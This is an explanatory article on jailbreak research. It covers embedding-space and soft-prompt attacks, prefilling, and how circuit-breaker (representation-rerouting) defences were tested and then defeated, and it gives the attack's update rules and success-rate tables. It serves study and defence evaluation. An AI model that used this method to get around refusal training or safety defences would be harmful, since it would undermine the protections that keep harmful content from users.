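# Embedding-space and soft-prompt attacks on circuit-breaker defences

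## Background: refusal training, embeddings and attacker access

Circuit breakers are a safety training method for large language models. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the method in June 2024 and reported that it made two open models resist almost every known way of extracting harmful answers. One of the attacks they tested directly adjusts the numbers at the model's input instead of changing the text. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-ran that attack with different settings in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and its success rate rose from 15.7% on one model and 9.6% on the other to 100% on both. The significance of this result depends on how a language model turns text into numbers, who can change those numbers, and how researchers measure success rates.

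### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are often whole words or fragments of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in a table. This row is the token embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. The embedding table is part of the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. The two models that Zou and colleagues protected have seven and eight billion weights, and each token embedding in them has 4,096 entries.

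A stack of layers then transforms the vectors. Each layer updates the vector at each token position, mixing in information from earlier positions. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations or internal representations, and circuit breakers act on these. The word "bank" has the same input vector in every sentence, but some layers later its vector depends on whether the text began with rivers or loans. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. This gives P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token yₜ given the request x and the answer so far. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

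The input vectors don't have to come from the embedding table, because the layers can process any vector of the right length. A vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, about 128,000 tokens, occupies only that many points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the rest of the space corresponds to no text.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text of all kinds, including text about how to do harm. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as fine-tuning on safety data, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights based on which answers people prefer.

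Much of the effect of refusal training is on the beginning of the answer. According to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), it often teaches models to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. Knowledge acquired in pretraining can remain in the weights, and a jailbreak is a procedure for extracting it despite the refusal training. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), formally defines a jailbreak as an attack that transforms a harmful request the model would normally refuse into a different prompt, and that succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request because the transformed prompt may no longer resemble that request.

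That definition assumes that the attack produces a prompt made of ordinary text or tokens. Discrete attacks do this, but an embedding-space attack produces a soft prompt, which is a sequence of optimised input vectors that nobody can type.

### What an attacker can reach

Most users of a commercial model can only send text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who also receive the model's scores for possible next tokens from those who receive only the finished output. The scores make it much easier to search for working prompts, because they show whether a failed attempt came close. In both cases, the provider's tokeniser and embedding table convert the text into vectors, so every input vector is a row of the table. Models that accept images are a partial exception, because an image encoder turns pixel values into vectors that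 need not be in the table, but the attacker is still limited to vectors the encoder can produce.

Some attackers can also write the start of the model's answer, a technique known as prefilling. The model then generates the rest of the answer, conditioned on the request and the attacker's tokens. If those tokens express agreement, the model is unlikely to refuse. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefilling strategies in a study of 50 models from six providers. On most of the large recent models, at least one strategy worked for nearly every harmful request; the most resistant, a reasoning model in the Qwen3-Next family, still complied with 75%.

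The provider of a hosted model decides whether customers can prefill its responses. Anthropic once recommended prefilling to control output format, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but the *Claude Platform release notes* for February 2026 state that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support it. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from their threat model, so their robustness results do not cover it. An attacker who can prefill still supplies text, which passes through the same embedding table.

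The third position is white-box access, which means having the weights and being able to read activations and compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. This attacker runs the model on their own hardware, so they can skip the embedding-table lookup and feed any vectors directly into the first layer. Attackers in the other two positions can't do this through an ordinary text interface, which is why Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks an unrealistically strong test for proprietary models and consider them relevant mostly to open ones. A white-box attacker can also retrain the weights, so a soft prompt is only one of their options.

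### Gradient descent on an input

To find a useful soft prompt, an attacker uses the procedure that trained the model, but freezes the weights and changes the input instead.

The attacker needs a single number, the loss, that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an affirmative target, the compliant opening of an answer. If that probability is one in a million, the loss is about 13.8; at one half it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero. The attacker then computes the gradient, which measures how much a very slight increase in each input number would change the loss. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient. The attacker changes each input number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, runs the model again, and repeats.

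The method comes from research on image classifiers, where the aim is to alter a picture so that the model mislabels it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step as

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here xᵢ is the current image, y its true label, L the loss, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α the step size. The sign is positive because this attacker wants to increase the loss on the true label. Proj pulls the result back to within a small distance of the original image, so the change stays hard to notice. Attacks on language models usually drop this limit because the attacker doesn't mind if the input looks strange. An unconstrained embedding-space attack can move its vectors any distance in any direction.

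Text-only attackers have a harder problem because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps. The best-known discrete attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps in a suffix appended to the request, then tests the candidates by running the model. Nasr and colleagues put this search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. Mazeika and colleagues measured about 20 minutes per test case on a seven-billion-parameter model with a high-end graphics processor. An attacker who can submit vectors directly doesn't need this search.

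### Attack success rates and the models that judge them

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. HarmBench, the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024, was an attempt to standardise it. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only and 110 involving images. For a behaviour y and test cases x₁ to x_N, the benchmark computes

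ASR = (1/N) · Σ c( f(xᵢ), y )

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response and c is a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model generates 512 tokens by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each test case has exactly one response.

Except in copyright cases, the classifier is a Llama 2 13B language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 69.9% for a method that only looks for stock refusal phrases. A clear attempt counts as a success even if, for example, the computer code in the answer contains errors. A high ASR therefore shows that the safeguard failed, but not whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm.

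Changing the judge can greatly change the measured ASR. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. Phrase matching put the attack's ASR at 96.0%, while a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%. The researchers read the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

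Subtler judge errors also distort comparisons. If α is now the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that two systems with the same true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both, can have measured rates of 46% and 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge makes a different mix of these two errors on each system's outputs.

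The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for GCG, but the first figure came from picking the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. They also got an ASR of 83% from Llama 2 7B Chat with a set of unmodified requests, by sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the model's word choice more random. Some of those requests were fairly innocuous, which inflates the figure. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses per request on a different set and got 100% or 50%, depending on the judge.

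It is fair to count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, because someone running a model at home can retry as often as they like and needs only one usable answer. But a success rate over many attempts measures something different from a single-attempt rate, and part of the rise that Schwinn and Geisler reported in July 2024 came from evaluating several outputs per request.

### Why a defence needs adaptive evaluation

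A low ASR can mean that a defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Researchers try to tell which by using adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence with attacks adjusted to it. They learned the need for this from work on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences from a single conference. Some defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, without fixing the underlying weakness. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced two more defended classifiers to 0% accuracy. They also dismissed tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since any serious attacker would take it into account. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues still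 got past all 13 defences they examined, generally with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. Those papers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without retuning it for the new one. Nasr and colleagues had similar results with language models, bypassing 12 defences, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. They argue that experiments cannot prove a defence robust and can only show that serious attempts to break it have failed.

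## Attacks on input embeddings before circuit breakers

Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a language model to a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze a model's weights and trained only a few extra vectors at its input. For models with more than a billion parameters, these vectors made up less than 0.01% of the total. An attacker can use the same procedure to train vectors that make the model comply with a harmful request.

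Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, showed that attacking input embeddings takes little computation, at a time when most jailbreak research dealt with text. Their attack needed an average of 8.8 passes through the network to make Llama 2 7B Chat open its answer with the affirmative target, and it succeeded for every request in the test set. These results cover only the opening of the answer, and in some cases the model then repeated one phrase instead of continuing.

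### The attack step by step

In February 2024 the group followed this with a full study, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024). They take the token embeddings of a harmful request and append a number of free vectors, which start from arbitrary values. They also write an affirmative target that agrees to the request and restates it. The target contains none of the harmful content, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answer in advance. As with prefilling, a model that has started to comply usually carries on.

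The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's predictions:

L = − Σₖ ln P(yₖ | e, v, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here e stands for the embeddings of the request, v for the free vectors, and yₖ for the k-th token of the target. The attacker runs the model once on the request, free vectors and target together, which gives the probability of each target token given everything before it.

The attacker then updates the free vectors. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

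vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − α · sign( ∇L( F(e ‖ vₜ), y ) )

where vₜ is the set of free vectors after t steps, ‖ joins two sequences end to end, F is the model with its weights frozen, and y is the whole target. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the free vectors, and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The minus sign in front of α makes each number move in the direction that lowers the loss.

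The sign function makes each number move by exactly α, however steep the loss is. In ordinary gradient descent, the size of the move depends on the gradient, so a step size that suits one model or request may be far too small for another. In the 2023 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues also succeeded without the sign function, but needed about ten times as many steps. For the 2024 study, they compared the signed update with four other update rules and found it the most stable.

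They update all the free vectors at once, with no limit on how far the vectors can move. They don't change the embeddings of the request, because an attack that does can fit the target so closely that the rest of the text deteriorates.

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two goals. An individual attack optimises a separate soft prompt for each request. A universal attack looks for one soft prompt that works on many requests, by minimising the average loss over a set of N of them:

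min over v of (1/N) · Σ L( F(eᵢ ‖ v), yᵢ )

Each request eᵢ has its own target yᵢ, but all requests share the vectors v. If v also works on requests outside the set, the attacker can append it to any new request without further optimisation. The vectors work only on the model they were optimised on, since every model has its own embedding space.

### Results on models with refusal training

Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on 520 harmful instructions and four open models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, Mistral, and LlamaGuard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. They counted a response as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so a harmless or nonsensical answer could count as a successful attack.

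They reported success in two ways. One figure uses only the response at the first step where the model produces the target. The other, the cumulative success rate, uses responses sampled at regular intervals throughout the optimisation and counts a request as broken if any of them is harmful. The table gives the results for individual attacks.

| Model | First affirmative response, 20 vectors | Cumulative, 20 vectors | Cumulative, 1 vector |
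|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 100% | 89.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | 98.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 93.3% | 97.9% | 99.4% |

The attack was the same, so the rise from 68.5% to 100% on Llama 2 came entirely from how successes were counted. Each sampled response came from a slightly different soft prompt, and for almost a third of the requests a later one worked where the first had failed. More optimisation did not always help. Universal soft prompts from the final step were less successful than some earlier ones, and on Vicuna the final universal prompt's success rate fell from 87.1% with five vectors to 71.2% with twenty. Optimisation can keep making a soft prompt better at producing the target even as the answer that follows gets worse.

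Universal attacks on Mistral reached a success rate of about 98% at most. They failed on a dozen instructions, eleven of them about illegal drugs. Individual attacks with a single vector reached 100% on the same model, so the failures seem to come from sharing one prompt among all requests.

Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal attack on 130 instructions and tested it on the other 390. It succeeded on 93.6% of them after 90 steps, while fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its refusals reached 88.8%. The fine-tuning run was small, with 50 steps on 100 examples, so the comparison is better evidence that soft prompts need little compute than that they outperform retraining in general. In the NeurIPS version of *Soft Prompt Threats* later that year, which used HarmBench and its classifier, the universal attack reached 91.6% after 20 steps, against the same 88.8% for fine-tuning.

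The conference version also reports that an individual embedding-space attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, while the discrete attack GCG took more than 22 minutes.

The attacked models produced fluent text. Schwinn and colleagues found that perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well, was lower under attack than without it on every model. This is weak evidence of quality, because repetitive text is also predictable. A classifier rated the answers as significantly more toxic under attack on three of the four models, but not on Vicuna. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were correct, or whether optimising for an affirmative opening makes a model invent more.

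### Recovering facts that a model had supposedly forgotten

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 simple questions about the books, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. The best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. The attack's targets never contained the answers, so the attack did not supply them.

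The comparison favours the attack because the original model was scored on one answer per question, while the attack got credit if the right answer appeared in any of many outputs, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. With ordinary outputs alone, the best attack reached 25.5%. Sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question without an attack reached 27.8%, so repeated sampling was enough to recover much of the forgotten knowledge.

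Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection, that soft prompts can elicit text a model never learned. They optimised soft prompts to produce specific sentences about fictitious authors and counted how many vectors this took. A Llama 2 model trained on the sentences needed 2.95 vectors on average. Models that had unlearned them by seven different methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the base model, which had never seen them, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues could also elicit random strings of more than 150 characters with one vector and more than 400 with ten.

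The objection applies fully only when the optimisation target contains the text in question. The target in the Harry Potter experiment did not contain the names of characters and places, so they must have come from somewhere else, most plausibly the weights. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A soft prompt can make almost any model write an affirmative opening as its target, so only the text after that opening can be evidence that the model knows how to do what it agreed to do.

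### Why free vectors are stronger than tokens

Every token prompt is also a sequence of input vectors, each taken from the embedding table. A soft prompt can use any vectors, so the best soft prompt of a given length must be at least as good as the best token prompt of that length. Li and Liang (2021) made this point about ordinary tasks in *Prefix-Tuning*, ranking discrete prompts below free input vectors in expressive power, and free input vectors below vectors inserted at every layer. However, a particular run of gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt.

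An attacker who can set input vectors directly has far more options than one who must pick tokens. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so choosing one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and filling 20 positions takes about 339 bits. An attacker who sets the vectors for those positions instead chooses 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 1.3 million bits, nearly 3,900 times as many.

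All these numbers contribute to each step of the attack. For a small enough α, one signed step lowers the loss by about α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If changing each of the 81,920 numbers lowers the loss by 0.0001, the whole step lowers it by about 8.2, which multiplies the target's probability by roughly 3,600.

Not all of the 1.3 million bits are usable, because the model cannot distinguish every tiny change in its input. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much control an attacker actually gets. He worked with eight models of between 33 million and 2.8 billion weights, and used random tokens both as context and as target, so that ordinary knowledge of language would not help. He then adjusted the input vectors at the first a positions and recorded the target length at which the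 attack's success rate fell to 50%. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

t_max = κ · a

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate with one input vector. From it he computes the attack resistance,

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

where d is the number of entries in a vector, p the number of bits per entry and V the size of the vocabulary. The attack resistance is the number of input bits that the attacker must control to determine one bit of output. For most of the models it was between 15 and 29.

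On the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, one free vector controlled about 24 output tokens. When Fort replaced input tokens instead, he needed about eight of them to control one output token, so the vector attack was about 200 times as strong per position. A simple count of bits would predict a factor of about 520, which is too high because tokens are more efficient per bit, with an attack resistance of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for free vectors. Fort attributes this to the model having received only tokens during training.

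The attack multiplier depends on more than the number of dimensions. Phi-1 and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights both use vectors of 2,048 entries, yet the multiplier was 43 on Phi-1 and 128 on Pythia. Fort also expects adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, to change its resistance to them. A defence might therefore be able to reduce how much an attacker can do with each vector.

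An attacker had even more control in later measurements on a larger model. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one input vector until Llama 3.1 8B reproduced a chosen text with at least 99% accuracy. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens of a book and up to 792 tokens of random words. On random words, the vector accounted for about 620 correct tokens on average, compared with about 190 expected from an attack resistance of 20. An affirmative target is usually a single sentence, so one vector has far more capacity than the attack requires.

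A model can reproduce a text stored in an input vector without understanding it. The experiments in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) suggest that fairly fixed circuits replay the text, and the model loses capability on other tasks when such a vector is in its input. This fits with earlier results in which soft prompts for jailbreaks and unlearning sometimes got worse with more optimisation or more vectors.

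Capacity is only part of the explanation, because token prompts also have enough. By the same count, raising the probability of a target from one in a million to near certainty takes about 20 bits, far fewer than the 339 available in 20 tokens. Text-only attackers lack an efficient way to search. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding the best token prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single request and answer. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it does not rule out a fast search on a real one, and GCG often finds working prompts. Gradient descent on free vectors has no guarantee of success either, but in the experiments of 2023 and 2024 it usually succeeded within a few dozen steps.

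A soft prompt can't easily be turned back into text. Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding and found that the attack stopped working. They had more success using a universal soft prompt to make Llama 2 write jailbreaks in ordinary language. These jailbreaks reached an ASR of 43.6% with 200 attempts per request. Without the soft prompt, the model generally declined to write any.

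### What researchers could expect by mid-2024

For image classifiers, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could even replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Schwinn and Geisler cited this expectation in July 2024 when they questioned the robustness of circuit breakers, though they acknowledged that it might not apply directly to language models. Earlier results on language models supported it. In February, an attack using 20 free vectors and repeated sampling had reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2, the most resistant of the four models tested.

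The reservation matters because the attacker's loss measures success less directly for a language model than for a classifier. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier assigns the wrong label, which is what the loss measures. For a language model, the loss measures only the probability of the opening, while the judge assesses the answer that follows. A defence could in principle let the model write the opening and still prevent harmful output afterwards.

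Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to interrupt harmful output. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), they tested several attacks, including one that optimises input embeddings to obtain an affirmative response. When such an attack fails, the optimiser may never have produced that response. This would suggest a badly tuned attack, because unconstrained embeddings easily force a chosen sentence out of other models. If the model does write the affirmative response but then gives no harmful answer, the defence is the more plausible explanation. The attack's success rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

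## The circuit-breaker method and its robustness claims, June 2024

Refusal training changes what a model writes, mostly at the start of its response. Circuit breakers instead change the activations in the middle of the network. Zou and colleagues expected these activations to be similar whenever a model is about to write something harmful, whatever the input. Their main training method, representation rerouting (RR), pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values so that the later layers can't use them to continue the text. RR also trains the model to keep its activations for all other text unchanged.

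### Two sets of training text

RR needs examples of both kinds of text, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* calls the circuit breaker set and the retain set. To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues prompted a language model without safeguards to write short harmful requests and answers to them in many categories of harm. Because they planned to test on HarmBench, they removed examples that closely resembled its standard requests. They filtered using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, which catches near-copies but can miss reworded requests.

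The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a dataset for studying exaggerated refusals. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues also added examples of the model refusing harmful requests, because RR might otherwise have damaged the model's existing refusals.

Llama 3's refusal training caused another difficulty. When a text starts with a harmful request, the model's activations may be those that precede a refusal, which RR should leave unchanged. To avoid these activations, Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. Adding these examples lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversational ability, from 8.0 to 7.7.

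### The rerouting loss and the retain loss

Training compares the frozen original model with a copy that has the same weights plus low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the weight matrices. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For example, a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and computed the rerouting loss from the activations at layers 10 and 20. Both models have 32 layers, so training left the last eleven unchanged.

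At each training step, both versions process the same harmful text. Let h be the original model's activation vector for some token at one of the two layers, and h′ the corresponding vector in the model with adapters. The rerouting loss is

Lₛ = ReLU( (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero.

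Suppose the vectors had only two entries and h were (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, h′ is also (3, 4), so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves h′ to (5, 0), the loss falls to 15/25 = 0.6. At (4, −3) the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is zero. At (0, −5) the cosine would be −0.8, but ReLU turns this into zero, so moving h′ past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. A vector pointing exactly away from h would be a poor result anyway, because it contains the same information with the sign reversed. The length of h′ doesn't affect the loss either, so (8, −6) has the same loss as (4, −3).

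The loss determines which direction the new activation must avoid, but hardly restricts where it ends up. In two dimensions, only one line through the origin is orthogonal to h, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the orthogonal vectors fill a space of 4,095 dimensions.

The two versions also process text from the retain set. If r and r′ are their activations there, the retain loss is the straight-line distance between them:

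Lᵣ = ‖r − r′‖₂

For r = (3, 4) and r′ = (3, 3), this is 1. Unlike the rerouting loss, it penalises changes in length as well as direction.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change from step to step:

L = cₛ Lₛ + cᵣ Lᵣ, where cₛ = α(1 − t/2T) and cᵣ = α · t/2T

Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps and α an overall scale. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and T = 150. The rerouting and retain weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Training therefore concentrates first on disrupting harmful activations, then puts gradually more weight on preserving the others. In the preprint, the two weight formulas are swapped, which contradicts the description in its appendix; the conference version matches the order given here. Training took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

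Zou and colleagues also tried losses that push harmful activations towards random vectors. On Llama 3, two of these failed to converge, including one adapted from the unlearning method RMU, and a third left the average ASR at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, the RMU loss gave a lower ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss was the better compromise across both models.

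### What the user sees

If someone simply asks for something harmful, the model should still refuse in ordinary words, as it did before. RR matters when an attack gets past the refusal. In Zou and colleagues' introductory example, the attacked model agrees to help and starts a numbered list, but after two words of the first step it produces only end-of-text markers. In other examples, the answer turns into fragments of words or scattered punctuation. The user gets no explanation because the rerouting loss pushes activations away from their old direction without steering them towards a refusal. Zou and colleagues mention refusal as a possible destination but leave it to future work.

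"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" compared Llama 3's activations with and without representation rerouting (RR) on an answer prefilled with the opening of some dangerous instructions. The activations stayed similar at layer 5. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was processing the prefilled words, before it had generated any of its own. The activation vectors often became much longer too, although the rerouting loss does not depend on length.

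The change came later when a key word in the prefilled text was disguised. Mistral with RR began to continue the instructions, then produced nonsense. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack, and say that the model breaks off before it reveals harmful knowledge. The traces cover only a few prompts, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how reliably it acts in time.

### Why the defence should work against any attack

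Adversarial training protects a model against the attacks used in training, but often fails against new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers avoid this problem because they disrupt the representation that produces a harmful answer, which in their view does not depend on the input that elicited it. The defence should therefore work whether the attacker uses a made-up story, a GCG suffix or a soft prompt. Developers would need to collect examples that cover the harmful outputs, but would not need to anticipate every attack. Longer answers also favour the defence, because each step of the generation is another chance to interrupt it.

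Zou and colleagues describe their aim using safety engineering's distinction between a hazard, exposure to it, and particular vulnerabilities. Input filters reduce a model's exposure to attacks, and adversarial training removes individual vulnerabilities. They want circuit breakers to remove the hazard itself, by which they mean the model's ability to produce harmful output. This is a much stronger claim than claiming a low attack success rate, because a model can resist every attack in a test and still be able to produce harmful output.

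The method's weak point is its assumption that a harmful answer always requires a representation that training has disrupted. RR changes activations on ordinary text written by another language model, but a soft prompt can cause activations that no text would. The rerouting loss also only makes the new activations orthogonal to the old ones, so they could still contain information that the unchanged last eleven layers can turn into a harmful answer. Training does not delete the harmful knowledge, so an optimiser with enough control over the input might find another way to reach it.

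### The reported results

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct v2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct on HarmBench, with and without RR, and checked the classifier's results by hand. Their attacks included human-written jailbreaks, three automated methods that produce readable jailbreaks (AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR), GCG, translation into six other languages, and prefilling. They also used two attacks that change vectors instead of text, the embedding-space attack and the RepE attack. The RepE attack adds a vector to the activations in several layers to make the model less likely to refuse.

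For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG, and their own model Cygnet, which combines RR with other ways of controlling representations. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Test | Llama 3 | Llama 3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral | Mistral + RR | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Human-written | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
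| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding-space | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| RepE | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
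| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |

RR lowered the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and by 90% on Llama 3. The prefilling results fit the proposed mechanism especially well, because prefilling gets past refusals that depend on the first few words, yet it worked on fewer than 5% of requests with RR. The adversarially trained R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than Mistral with RR did, but TAP-T still succeeded against it on 68.7% of requests, which supports the criticism that adversarial training doesn't carry over well to new attacks.

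Zou and colleagues describe these attacks as unseen, and the training data did not contain them. But the team chose the training settings by testing on fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. They give no error bars, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

The embedding-space results look odd compared with the others. On Mistral with RR, PAIR and TAP-T both had a higher ASR than the embedding-space attack, although they can only use text. With enough vectors, a well-optimised soft prompt should do at least as well as any text. Even without RR, the attack failed on about a fifth of the requests to Llama 3. These results suggest that the attack was weak, and Schwinn and Geisler confirmed this in July by changing it until it reached 100% ASR on both models with RR. Zou and colleagues did not report how often the attack produced its affirmative opening, so their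 figures don't show whether the optimiser failed or RR interrupted the answer.

RR had little effect on capability. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama 3. The largest single-test loss was about two points, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. Both models refused somewhat more harmless requests than before. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, but it had received only supervised fine-tuning, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

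Cygnet did better still. Its capability scores were higher than those of Llama 3 Instruct, and only the embedding-space attack succeeded against it, on 7.9% of requests. Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, although the averages in the table, 38.1% and 0.8%, differ by a factor of just under 50. They do not specify the other control methods used in Cygnet, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from RR. Several of the researchers worked at Gray Swan AI, a company that sells tools for testing AI models and presented Cygnet as an example of a model tuned for maximal safety.

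### Images, agents and a simpler alternative

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images. Like an embedding-space attack, their attack on this model uses gradients to adjust continuous inputs, but it changes pixels and keeps each change within a fixed limit. Over 133 pairs of images and harmful requests, RR reduced the ASR under attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. A prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe requests did not reduce it, and the ASR was 96.2%.

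Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud, to test AI agents, which act by calling software functions. When they forced Llama 3 to begin its response with a function call, an attack much like prefilling, it took harmful actions on 82% of requests without RR and 14% with it.

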